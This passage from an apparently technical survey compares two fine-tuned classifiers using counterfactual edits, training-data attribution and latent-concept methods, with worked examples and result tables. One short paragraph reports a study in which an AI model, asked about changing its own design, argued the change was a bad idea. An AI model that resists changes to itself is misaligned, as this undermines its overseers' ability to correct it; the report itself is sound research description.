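BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as people do, but service seems to affect its ratings by almost half a star too much. The effects hardly vary between seeds, whereas the token scores of the 200 CamemBERT models vary a lot. A 0.2-star difference between two training recipes in the effect of service would be well above the variation from retraining. These are averages, though, so they could hide differences between seeds on individual reviews.

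The dataset also suits comparisons between architectures. The appendix of *CEBaB* gives scores for four kinds of model trained on the same reviews. On the five-star task, BERT and RoBERTa both scored 0.70 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), GPT-2 scored 0.65, and an older recurrent network scored 0.60. BERT and RoBERTa therefore have equal test scores and the same fine-tuning data, and the edits could show whether they differ in how much weight they give to food and service. Abraham and colleagues instead used the models to test how well explanation methods predict the effects of edits. Almost all the methods did worse than a simple baseline, which replaced the human edit with another real review that had the desired combination of aspects. A developer who can't afford human edits could try the same substitute.

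The human edits cost 25 cents each, or about $3,200 for the whole dataset before any labelling. Edits of the same review with the same goal can also vary. Of the 176 such pairs in the dataset, most differ by at most one star, but some differ by more. An odd edit does less harm in a comparison than in a study of one model, since both models receive the same text. A more serious limit is that someone had to choose the four aspects in advance. If A and B differ in how they handle sarcasm, edits to the food and the service may never reveal that difference.

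### Searching for texts that separate two models

A program can instead search directly for texts on which two models differ. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) did this with nine language models, ranging from tables of word frequencies to GPT-2. They first drew random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit comments and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The models usually agreed, so the random pairs revealed no significant differences in how well the models predicted human choices.

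The researchers then searched the comments for "controversial" pairs, on which two models had opposite preferences. One such pair separated GPT-2 from another language model, ELECTRA:

| Sentence | Log-probability in GPT-2 | Log-probability in ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand." | −50.72 | −38.54 |
| "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him." | −32.26 | −58.26 |

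GPT-2 strongly prefers the second sentence and ELECTRA the first. All ten people who saw this pair thought they were more likely to encounter the first.

Golan and colleagues also created such pairs by editing. They replaced words in a natural sentence to make it as improbable as possible for one model without lowering its probability in the other. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", lowering the probability in GPT-2 produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", while lowering it in ELECTRA produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". These edits depend on both models, so they avoid the main weakness of ordinary counterfactuals. The edited pairs separated the models even more clearly than the natural ones, and GPT-2 matched human choices best overall. Golan and colleagues suggest that a similar search could find well-formed texts on which two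 sentiment classifiers disagree.

The search picks extreme cases, so it can't show how often two models differ in ordinary use. It doesn't explain the differences either. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not readily answer why these failed predictions arise". GPT-2 may prefer the sentence about Vernon Roche because it has learned the name, because the sentence sounds like conversation, or for some other reason, and one pair of sentences isn't enough to tell which. The models were also trained on different texts, which could account for some of the differences.

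Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, tried to measure how common such differences are without relying on any collection of texts. They consider every sequence of, say, 25 tokens whose error under a model falls in a chosen low range. (They avoid the very lowest errors, which belong to repetitive strings such as "the, the, the".) There are far too many sequences to list, so the program samples them:

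1. Start from random tokens and keep altering them, favouring changes that make the text more probable under the first model.
2. Reweight the resulting texts so that every sequence in the range counts equally.
3. Give the texts to the second model and record the difference between the two models' errors.
4. Repeat with the models exchanged, and put the two sets of counts on one scale using the texts that fall in the range for both models.

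Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight-digit strings, where they could also check all 100 million possibilities, and the sampled proportions came close to the true ones. They then compared GPT-2 small with GPT-2 medium, which differ in size but were trained on the same web text. GPT-2 medium had a higher error on about 98% of the texts sampled from GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 small had a higher error on about 99% of those from GPT-2 medium.

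Those figures look dramatic partly because they count any difference, however small. The program also selects each text because one model finds it probable, so a different model will tend to find it less probable. But selection can't be the only cause. When Liu and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a copy that had a little random noise added to its weights, the original had a lower error than the copy on almost all of the texts selected for the copy.

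The counts don't show what kind of text divides the models, so Liu and colleagues read some of the samples with the largest differences. GPT-2 medium assigned low probability to some of GPT-2 small's texts about databases, and GPT-2 small assigned low probability to some of GPT-2 medium's texts about media decoders and computer hardware. The samples were often poor text. In one range of differences, people gave them average ratings of only 0.56 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 (completely bad) to 1 (perfectly good).

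### From examples to a pattern

Using the same inputs for both models makes the examples comparable, but someone still has to notice what they have in common, put it into words and check that it is true. The 600 reviews on which A and B disagree were already comparable in this way, since both models had classified them. More edits or a wider search would produce more examples, and perhaps better ones, but they would still need to be interpreted.

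The checking is easy to get wrong, because a pattern that is common in the disputed reviews may be just as common in the rest. For example, if 120 of the 600 disputed reviews mention delivery, and so do 1,880 of the 9,400 on which A and B agree, the share is 20% in both groups, so mentioning delivery doesn't distinguish them. A reader who tries enough patterns will also find some that separate the groups by chance, and can rule these out only by testing them on reviews that weren't used to find them.

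Even a pattern that passes this test may only accompany the real cause. Perhaps A and B disagree more often about late deliveries because people who write about them tend to mix praise with complaints. A developer can test this with edited pairs, adding a late delivery to a review without changing its tone, or mixing the tone without mentioning delivery, and then running both models on the results. Language models can now help find and name patterns, as a later section describes, but their suggestions need the same checks.

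## Influential training examples: a shared index with unstable scores

Training-data attribution explains a prediction by giving each training example a score that estimates how much it contributed. Models A and B learned from the same labelled reviews, so a developer can compare the score of training review number 4,127 in A with its score in B. This shared set of examples is an advantage over counterfactuals, which explain a prediction with an edited text that may not work on another model.

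Two models' scores can also be compared token by token, but only within one review, because the next review has different tokens. The training examples are the same for every test review, so the scores for 1,000 test reviews form a table with one column per training example. A program can search this table for patterns without anyone deciding which words belong together.

### Three ways to score a training example

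The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, define it as follows. Train a model on all the data and record its loss, or error, on a test example. Then remove one training example x and retrain with the same settings and the same initial weights. The influence of x is

I(x, x_test) = loss on x_test without x − loss on x_test with x.

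A positive score means that the model does worse without x, so x was helping. With 10,000 training reviews, this takes 10,000 retrainings.

Influence functions estimate the same quantity without retraining:

I(x, x_test) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the model's weights. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The product H⁻¹∇L(x), divided by n, estimates how far the weights would move if x were removed from the training data. Multiplying by ∇L(x_test) converts that movement into an estimated change in the test loss.

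A model with a single weight θ, whose loss on a number y is ½(θ − y)², shows how accurate the estimate is. If the model is trained on 1, 2 and 6, the best weight is their average, 3. Removing the 6 lowers it to 1.5, a shift of −1.5. In the formula, H is 1 and the gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the estimated shift is −3/3 = −1. This estimate is a third too small, but with 1,000 examples it would be only 0.1% too small.

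Influence is harder to estimate for neural networks. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training reaches it, but a network's loss has many low points. The Hessian of a model with 100 million weights also has 10¹⁶ entries, so programs have to approximate it.

A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts a model's output from the list of training examples it learned from. Shah and colleagues use the linear form

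f(x, S′) ≈ Σ θₓⱼ, summed over the examples j in S′,

where f(x, S′) is the output on test example x after training on the subset S′. To find the weights θₓⱼ, a program trains thousands of models, each on a random half of the data, and records their outputs on x. It then fits a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each weight estimates how much example j changes the output on x when it is included. The same trained models serve for every test example, and because their seeds differ, the weights describe the average over seeds.

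### ModelDiff, step by step

Shah and colleagues built ModelDiff on these weights to compare two learning algorithms, or training recipes. The method works as follows:

1. Compute a datamodel for every test example under each algorithm. This gives two tables of weights, Θ⁽¹⁾ and Θ⁽²⁾, with a row for each test example and a column for each training example. Scale every row to length 1.
2. From each row of the first table, subtract its projection onto the matching row of the second. This removes the part that points in the same direction for both algorithms and leaves a residual.
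3. Run principal component analysis on the residuals. This finds the few weighted combinations of training examples, u, along which the residuals vary most.
4. For each combination, collect the test examples whose residuals lie closest to it.
5. Look at each group, guess what its members have in common, add that feature to other inputs, and measure how the models from each algorithm respond.

The subtraction in the second step is less tidy than it sounds. Take a test example that depends on three training examples, with these invented weights:

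| Training example | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.384 |
| **Second** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Third** | 0 | 0.8 | −0.288 |

The second training example matters only to algorithm 1 and correctly dominates the residual. But the first example keeps a residual of 0.384 although both algorithms give it the same weight, because the projection removes a shared direction rather than shared examples. The third has a negative residual although algorithm 1 doesn't use it.

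A check after the third step catches combinations that don't separate the algorithms. For each u, the program computes

Δ(u) = ‖Θ⁽¹⁾u‖² − ‖Θ⁽²⁾u‖².

Shah and colleagues proved that if the datamodels are exact, Δ(u) is the first algorithm's sensitivity to u minus the second's. Sensitivity is the squared change in average output, summed over the test examples, when each training example's chance of being included changes in proportion to its entry in u. A large Δ(u) means that this change affects the first algorithm's models more than the second's.

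### Spider webs, yellow patches and trucks

Shah and colleagues tried ModelDiff on three pairs of image-classification algorithms. One pair differed in data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. Another differed in whether the models had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and the third differed in learning rate and batch size. The table shows how much each added feature raised the models' average confidence in a label.

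| Feature added | Label | Rise in one group of models | Rise in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spider web** | spider | 11% with augmentation | 1% without |
| **Yellow polka dots** | salamander | 14% with augmentation | 2% without |
| **Yellow square** | landbird | 12% without pretraining | a fall with pretraining |
| **Human face** | landbird | up to 4% with pretraining | not significant without |
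| **Black-and-white patch** | dog | 14% with low learning rate and large batches | 9% with the opposite |
| **Two rectangles** | truck | 7% with low learning rate and large batches | 2% with the opposite |

These are averages over all the test images and over 500 models from each algorithm, so they can't be due to a single random seed. In the spider-web result, ModelDiff returned a group of spider photographs that all had webs in the background, unlike spider photographs picked at random. Training images with web-like patterns strongly affected predictions on this group only when the models were trained with augmentation.

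Shah and colleagues also found similar combinations of training examples when they applied ModelDiff only to test images on which the two algorithms' predictions agreed. ModelDiff can therefore detect when two algorithms reach the same label from different training examples.

Accuracy differed within all three pairs, though. It averaged 89% with augmentation and 81% without, 89% with pretraining and about 64% without, and 93% and 89% for the two optimiser settings. Recipes with similar accuracy might differ in subtler ways. The dog result comes closest to this, since the patch affected both groups of models and the gap was only five points.

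The computation is a bigger obstacle. Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 models per algorithm for the augmentation study and 50,000 for each of the others. In the pretraining study, datamodels estimated from a tenth as many models were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, but that still requires training 5,000 models per algorithm. If fine-tuning a review classifier took ten minutes, 5,000 runs for each of two recipes would take 69 days on one graphics processor, and pretraining a large language model that many times is not feasible.

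Someone also has to name what each group has in common. Shah and colleagues did this by eye, and for the pretraining study they also tried CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP's labels were "yellow", "canary" and "lemon" for the yellow birds, and "florists", "florist" and "faces" for the group with faces in the background, so a person still had to choose among them. Naming would take longer with text, because a person can see a spider web at a glance but would have to read forty reviews to find a pattern in them.

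ModelDiff cannot find any difference between A and B, however many models a developer trains, because A and B come from the same learning algorithm. They therefore share a single set of datamodels, and the residual is zero apart from estimation noise.

### Scores for one particular model

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain why this limit applies to most attribution methods. Let f be a model's output after training on some dataset, and let f̂ be a method's prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error splits into two parts:

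E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

A better method can shrink the first part. The second part is the variation between seeds, which no method that uses only the data can reduce. The disagreement between A and B consists entirely of this variation.

They fix the seed, so training always gives the same model from the same data and the second part is zero. They then estimate how this particular model would have turned out with different data, instead of how a new model would turn out on average. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, treats these as separate questions that need different methods.

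MAGIC works backwards through every step of one model's training run to compute how a small change in each example's weight would have changed the final output. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on Gemma-2B by removing random 1% portions of the fine-tuning data and retraining. Its predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

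A developer could run MAGIC on A and B, each with its own seed, and subtract the scores. MAGIC suits the comparison of two fixed models better than any other attribution method. It takes a lot of compute, because every output needs its own pass back through training, and the 600 disputed reviews would need 1,200 passes across the two models. The developer must also have recorded both runs exactly. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights has a proportionate effect. Ilyas and Engstrom say many standard procedures are not smooth unless someone modifies them.

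The length of the training run is another limit. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to complete training runs of a model with 86 million weights, and the numbers overflowed. With the overflow fixed, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of actual retraining, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for stretches of 100 training steps in a model with 152 million weights. So the method may work for a short fine-tuning run but fail for a whole pretraining run.

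Perfect scores would show which training reviews each model's answer depends on, for instance that A's answer to "good but slow" depends on reviews praising slow cooking and B's does not. Even so, the scores would not show what caused the difference between A and B, because both models were trained on the same data.

### How far the scores move with the seed

Most attribution methods need less compute than MAGIC and do not fix the seed. Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured how much such methods' scores change with the seed. They trained small image networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images, and varied either the initial weights or the data order. For each test image, they correlated the scores of all the training images between two runs.

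| Method | Correlation, new initial weights | Correlation, new data order | Shared among top 10%, new initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave-one-out** | 0.04 | 0.11 | 19% |
| **Influence functions** | 0.02 | 0.07 | 26% |
| **TracIn** | 0.78 | 0.85 | 56% |
| **Gradient dot product** | 0.78 | 0.93 | 59% |

The last method multiplies the gradient of the training example by that of the test example, and TracIn adds up such products over several points during training. (Two random lists would share 10% of their top tenth.)

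The gradient products were among the most stable methods, but they were also among the worst at finding corrupted training examples that Karthikeyan and Søgaard had planted. The gradient dot product's stability therefore doesn't show that it is the best of the four. A score can be stable because it mainly measures how similar two images are, which hardly depends on the model.

The near-zero figures for leave-one-out are more surprising, since the method measures a real effect by retraining. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) concludes that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Suppose removing one review shifts the log-odds on a test review by 0.01 on average, while the log-odds vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between a single pair of runs would be almost entirely noise, and a developer would need about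 800 runs with the review and 800 without it before the shift reached twice its standard error.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. The influence of a single example is often smaller than the variation caused by the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. They found some pairs of training and test examples whose influence exceeded this variation, but these were rare, and they recommend trusting the scores only for those.

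Redundancy adds to the problem. Karthikeyan and Søgaard give the example of two nearly identical training points that hold a decision boundary in place. Removing both moves the boundary, but removing either one changes almost nothing, so both would look unimportant if examples were scored one at a time.

Scores for groups should therefore be more stable, and some evidence supports this. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models for tabular data that were trained on artificial tasks. The stability of influence scores across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 for tasks grouped by the mechanism that generated them. Grouping also raised stability by 0.02 to 0.06 for the three other methods tested, so every method showed a modest gain.

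Results for language models are mixed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, to their training texts and reported rankings that stayed highly consistent across seeds. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own texts, and compared three runs with identical settings. The signal that identified the influential texts in one run did no better than chance in another. For one of the models, generating a fresh batch of texts reversed the result even without retraining. Some studies don't measure this variation. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of influence functions on small language models, used a single seed because of the cost and lists this as a limitation.

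### Building the randomness into the score

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence through a statistical test. A set of training examples S is influential if the outputs of many models trained with it would be easy to tell apart from the outputs of many models trained without it. If the two sets of outputs would overlap almost completely, any effect of S can't be distinguished from variation caused by the random seed.

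They express the result as a number μ, the distance between two bell curves of width 1 that would be equally hard to tell apart. They justify the bell curves with a version of the central limit theorem, because training consists of many small, similar steps.

Retraining hundreds of times would be too slow, so the f-INE algorithm takes its measurements during a single training run. At regular points, it compares the gradient of the test example with the gradients of a random batch that includes S, and with those of a batch that doesn't. The two sets of similarities replace the two collections of models.

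Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a standard set of instructions plus 50 slanted against Joe Biden. f-INE's top-ranked fifth of the data contained more than 60% of the slanted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, an established gradient method. Relative to their average size, f-INE's scores varied 64% less across three seeds than those from LESS.

Three seeds is a small sample, and a 64% reduction from an unstable method may still leave a lot of variation. The algorithm also measures variation within one training run, not between runs. Finally, f-INE is designed to give every seed the same scores. If A and B differ only in their seed, the better f-INE works, the less its scores can reveal about the differences between them.

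Mlodozeniec and colleagues also try to explain the variation itself. They define a training example's influence as the difference between two distributions of outputs over seeds, one with the example in the data and one without it. A developer can compare the averages, the variances, or the full distributions. In a small regression problem, different examples had the largest effect on the average output and the largest effect on the distribution. Removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution changed the average only modestly but made the models' answers vary much more.

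If A gives "good but slow" log-odds of +1 and B gives −1, other seeds will probably fall on both sides of zero as well. A developer would then do better to ask which training reviews, if removed, would bring the seeds closer together, rather than which ones made A say "positive". Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training images whose removal reduced the variance between seeds, and confirmed it by retraining, though they worked with small networks for digits and tables. Since the answer concerns all seeds, it would explain why a review is open to dispute but not why A answered "positive".

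### Disagreement between the methods

The scores also depend on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) is the broadest comparison for language models. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models separately on five tasks, producing 35 models, and scored 1,000 training documents per model with 12 methods. Some methods used gradients, while others used the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, or only shared words.

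Rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with those from embedding methods. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, only word overlap and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. This pattern changed little across base models, so it seems to be a property of the methods.

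Methods based on shared words or on a separate embedding model can't help compare A with B, because they don't use the internals of either model and so give both exactly the same scores. Methods based on gradients or internal states can give A and B different scores, but these two kinds of method may also list different influential reviews for the same model. As with token scores, both models need the same method, and a finding deserves more confidence if a second method of another kind also produces it.

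### Where comparison works

Two models trained on the same data share a list of training examples, so nobody has to construct one to compare them. ModelDiff used this list to find differences between training recipes without anyone having to name those differences in advance. The claim that example-based explanations are hard to compare across models is therefore too broad when the examples come from the training data.

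Training data can influence models of very different sizes in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 57 million and 760 million weights on ten different selections of data. A selection that raised or lowered the small model's loss generally did the same to the large one's. In image networks of different sizes, the most helpful training examples were largely the same, as were the most harmful.

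Reading the most influential training texts can also show how two models differ. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) compared these texts for two language models. In one query, an AI assistant was asked about a change to its own design and explained why the change would be a bad idea. The top texts for the model with 810 million weights typically shared only some words with the query, while those for the model with 52 billion weights were about the same subject. The larger model's top text discussed how to design the objectives of an advanced AI. The same pattern appeared for other queries, which makes it more convincing.

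The claim does hold for the scores of single examples in two particular runs, such as those that produced A and B. In that case, influence scores are more useful for suggesting explanations, which a developer then tests by retraining. Suppose that, according to the scores, A relies on 200 training reviews in which "slow" is praise, as in "slow-cooked", and B doesn't. The developer removes those 200 reviews and retrains both models with their original seeds. Removing any data disturbs the rest of a run, so the developer also needs several control runs that leave out 200 random reviews instead. Suppose A's log-odds on "good but slow" fall from +1 to −0.5 without the "slow-cooked" reviews, B's stay near −1, and the random removals change either model's log-odds by only about 0.2. Then A's positive answer depended on those reviews and B's negative answer did not.

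## Latent concepts: why those of one model do not line up with those of another

Latent concepts come from a model's own activations, whereas words, edited reviews and training reviews are text that exists outside the model. These concepts could help compare A with B because one concept can cover many texts. A label such as "complaint about late delivery" might sum up hundreds of reviews that have no word in common, which a list of token scores can't do.

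### A direction learned from labelled examples

At any given layer, a model represents a text as a vector h of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which looks for a direction in that space matching a concept that a person has chosen. To test "late delivery" in A, a developer would do the following:

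1. Collect reviews that complain about late delivery, and a random set of other reviews. Record A's activations on both sets.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Let v be the vector of length 1 at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the late-delivery side.
3. For each review that A labels negative, compute S = ∇f(h) · v, where f is A's output for "negative" as a function of h. If S is positive, a small step along v makes A's answer more negative.
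4. Report the share of these reviews for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

A linear classifier will find some direction even between two random sets of reviews. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random sets and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from those of random directions.

A TCAV result is easy to read because the developer named the concept beforehand. But TCAV can't reveal a difference that nobody thought to test, and *CEBaB* has the same limitation because it covers only four aspects of restaurant reviews.

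### Clusters of word representations

Clustering finds groups without labelled examples. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, use it to explain single predictions. Their method, LACOAT, works as follows:

1. Run the training texts through the model and record a vector for each word in its context. Leave out words that occur fewer than five times, and keep at most 20 random occurrences of each other word.
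2. Treat every vector as a cluster of its own, then keep merging the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. Stop at 400 or 600 clusters, depending on the task. Each cluster is a latent concept.
3. For a new text, compute Integrated Gradients scores and select the top tokens that together hold half of the total score.
4. Assign the vector of each selected token to a cluster, using a classifier trained on the clusters from step 2.
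5. Give the text and samples from the cluster to ChatGPT, which summarises what they have in common. ChatGPT does not see the model's prediction.

A word can belong to several concepts, depending on its context. "Trump" as a verb falls into one cluster, and "Trump" in the names of towers falls into another.

In the last layer of a sentiment classifier, the highest-scoring token is usually a special marker that stands for the whole text, so the clusters contain whole reviews. In one example, BERT labelled a negative review positive, and the review's cluster was a mixture of praise and criticism. Changing "laughing" to "kidding" corrected the label and moved the review to a cluster of criticism.

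Four people judged LACOAT's output on 50 test examples. They found the clusters relevant and helpful for understanding the prediction, but the written summaries helped mostly when the model was right. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues manipulated the representation of the most important concept and changed up to 46% of predictions, so the clusters have some connection with behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoder features

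Clustering puts each vector into one group, but a review can be about food, late delivery and price at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each vector as a sum of several features. It computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and allows no negative ones. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

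‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using too many features. A common penalty, called L1, is the sum of the entries of z. A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest entries. For GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, an autoencoder might have 16,384 features and use 64 of them for each token. Another language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a label for that feature.

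An autoencoder's loss does not include the model's predictions, so the autoencoder can learn features for patterns that make up much of the activations but have little effect on the model's behaviour.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose the next step of a model multiplies h by a weight matrix W. A second model can rotate every activation vector with a matrix R and use the weights WRᵀ instead. Since RᵀR is the identity,

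(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh,

and the two models give the same output for every input. The table shows an example with two numbers per word and a rotation by 90 degrees. The first model's output weights are (1, −1) and the second's are (1, 1).

| Word | Activations, first model | Activations, second model | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **good** | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| **great** | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 2 |
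| **slow** | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | −2 |

All three words have new coordinates in the second model. The direction (1, −1) separates praise from complaint in the first model, but it no longer does so when copied to the second, where it gives "good" and "slow" the same value, −2.

Rotation preserves the distances between words. "Good" is √2 away from "great" and √8 away from "slow" in both models, so a clustering method that uses only distances will form the same groups. TCAV scores also stay the same if the same labelled examples are available for both models, because v and the gradient rotate together and their product doesn't change. An autoencoder can also rotate with the model. With encoder W_encRᵀ and decoder RW_dec, it has the same feature activity and loss as before. But a developer can't carry over a coordinate, a direction, or the number of a cluster or feature. "Feature 12" refers only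 to a position in one list, and shuffling the list doesn't change what the autoencoder computes.

In a transformer, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to can be rotated in this way almost exactly, if all the weights connected to it change to match. There is therefore no reason to expect two models pretrained from different random weights to use the same coordinates. But A and B started from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning may have moved their coordinates only a little. When Ciaperoni and colleagues put the original model's activations into its fine-tuned version, the urgent-care rate partly recovered, which would be unlikely if the two models used unrelated coordinates.

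### Different groups and different labels

Models trained separately can group words differently, so they are not just rotated copies of each other. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and its multilingual relative XLM-R on identical data, then compared the latent concepts that explained their predictions for the same input. Both models gave the correct label, but the concept in XLM-R was a large, varied cluster with many words from finance and economics, while the one in RoBERTa was a small cluster, mostly of units of measurement. Rotation can't explain this difference, because it doesn't change which words are grouped together. However, the two models had different pretraining data, so the difference may not come from fine-tuning, and one example can't show how common such differences are.

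Labels can differ even where the clusters match. A program that labels each model's clusters separately might call one cluster "units of measurement" and a nearly identical one in the other model "quantities". Clusters with the same label can also differ in content. For example, two clusters labelled "negative opinions" might contain different complaints.

### Two autoencoders for one model

Training an autoencoder twice on the same model can yield different concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the autoencoder's initial weights. They then matched each feature of one autoencoder with a feature of the other to maximise the average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using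 the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of a model share only some of their features. The overlap was only 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for those with 32,000 features on a layer of Pythia 160M. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Autoencoders with more features overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

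Features without a counterpart can still look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer words. A developer who found the court feature in an autoencoder for A but not in one for B could easily conclude that only A represents court citations. However, a second autoencoder for A might lack the feature too.

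*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a 2026 reply, asked whether the features that appear in only some training runs matter. It trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, much more than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionary was smaller and the test compared only decoder vectors.

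Unstable features had little effect individually. The researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often. Even so, switching off the unstable features worsened both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far less than switching off the stable ones. Unstable features also tended to have shallower explanations. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% of those for stable features.

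The unstable features were more reproducible as a group than individually. The directions they spanned in one run accounted well for the unstable features of other runs, although the individual directions differed. The researchers showed how this can happen using artificial activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can span the same plane, and each seed led to a different set. The researchers say this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same origin.

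The type of autoencoder matters as well. These figures are for the same GPT-2 layer and a similar number of active features per token:

| Autoencoder | Variance reconstructed | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1 penalty** | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| **TopK** | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| **JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature)** | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 version is the most repeatable but reconstructs its input least accurately. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK version to about 8%, where it levelled off.

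The reply makes seed dependence less worrying for someone who wants to know how one model works on average, but it is less reassuring for someone comparing two models. A and B disagree on only 6% of reviews, and a feature that hardly affects average error could still matter on those reviews. A reproducible subspace is also harder to interpret than a feature, because it has no single direction to label.

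If a developer trains one autoencoder on A and one on B, their features can differ because of the autoencoders' seeds as well as because of the models. Suppose that 40% of the features match. If two autoencoders trained on A with different seeds match on only 42%, seeds alone could explain nearly all of the mismatch between A and B, whereas a 90% match would be strong evidence that the models differ. The developer therefore needs at least two autoencoders for each model. Plausible labels don't show that features are stable across seeds, since autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also received plausible labels, even though most of their features did not reappear across seeds.

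### The texts and the method

All of these concepts also depend on the probe dataset, the examples used to find them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same image model using different probe datasets and got very different explanations. They concluded that such an explanation may not hold outside its probe dataset. They also found that many concepts were harder for a model to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, and that people could use at most about 32 concepts in practice, far fewer than most methods supply.

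A developer comparing A with B can at least use the same reviews for both, so the probe data won't create a difference. But if those reviews contain no sarcasm, no method will find a concept for it in either model, and any difference in how the two models represent sarcasm will be missed.

The choice of method can reverse a comparison between models. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) replace clusters with a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors, and assign each word to one vector. Their main version, CLVQ-VAE, uses a lower layer's activations to reconstruct those of a higher layer. To test the concepts, they took the most influential word in each text, removed the direction of its concept from the text's representation, and measured how far a simple classifier's accuracy fell. The table gives the fall in accuracy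 for two models fine-tuned on the same toxic-comment data.

| Method | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| **Clustering** | 38.3% | 15.8% |
| **CLVQ-VAE** | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| **Codebook for a single layer** | 1.1% | 10.2% |
| **Autoencoder across layers** | −0.6% | 7.3% |

Removing the main concept found by clustering or CLVQ-VAE harms RoBERTa about twice as much as BERT, while removing the one found by either of the other two methods noticeably harms only BERT. Garg and colleagues designed this test to compare methods, and it works well for that, but a developer who used one method to compare the models could conclude that either model is harmed more, depending on the method.

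### Matching concepts afterwards

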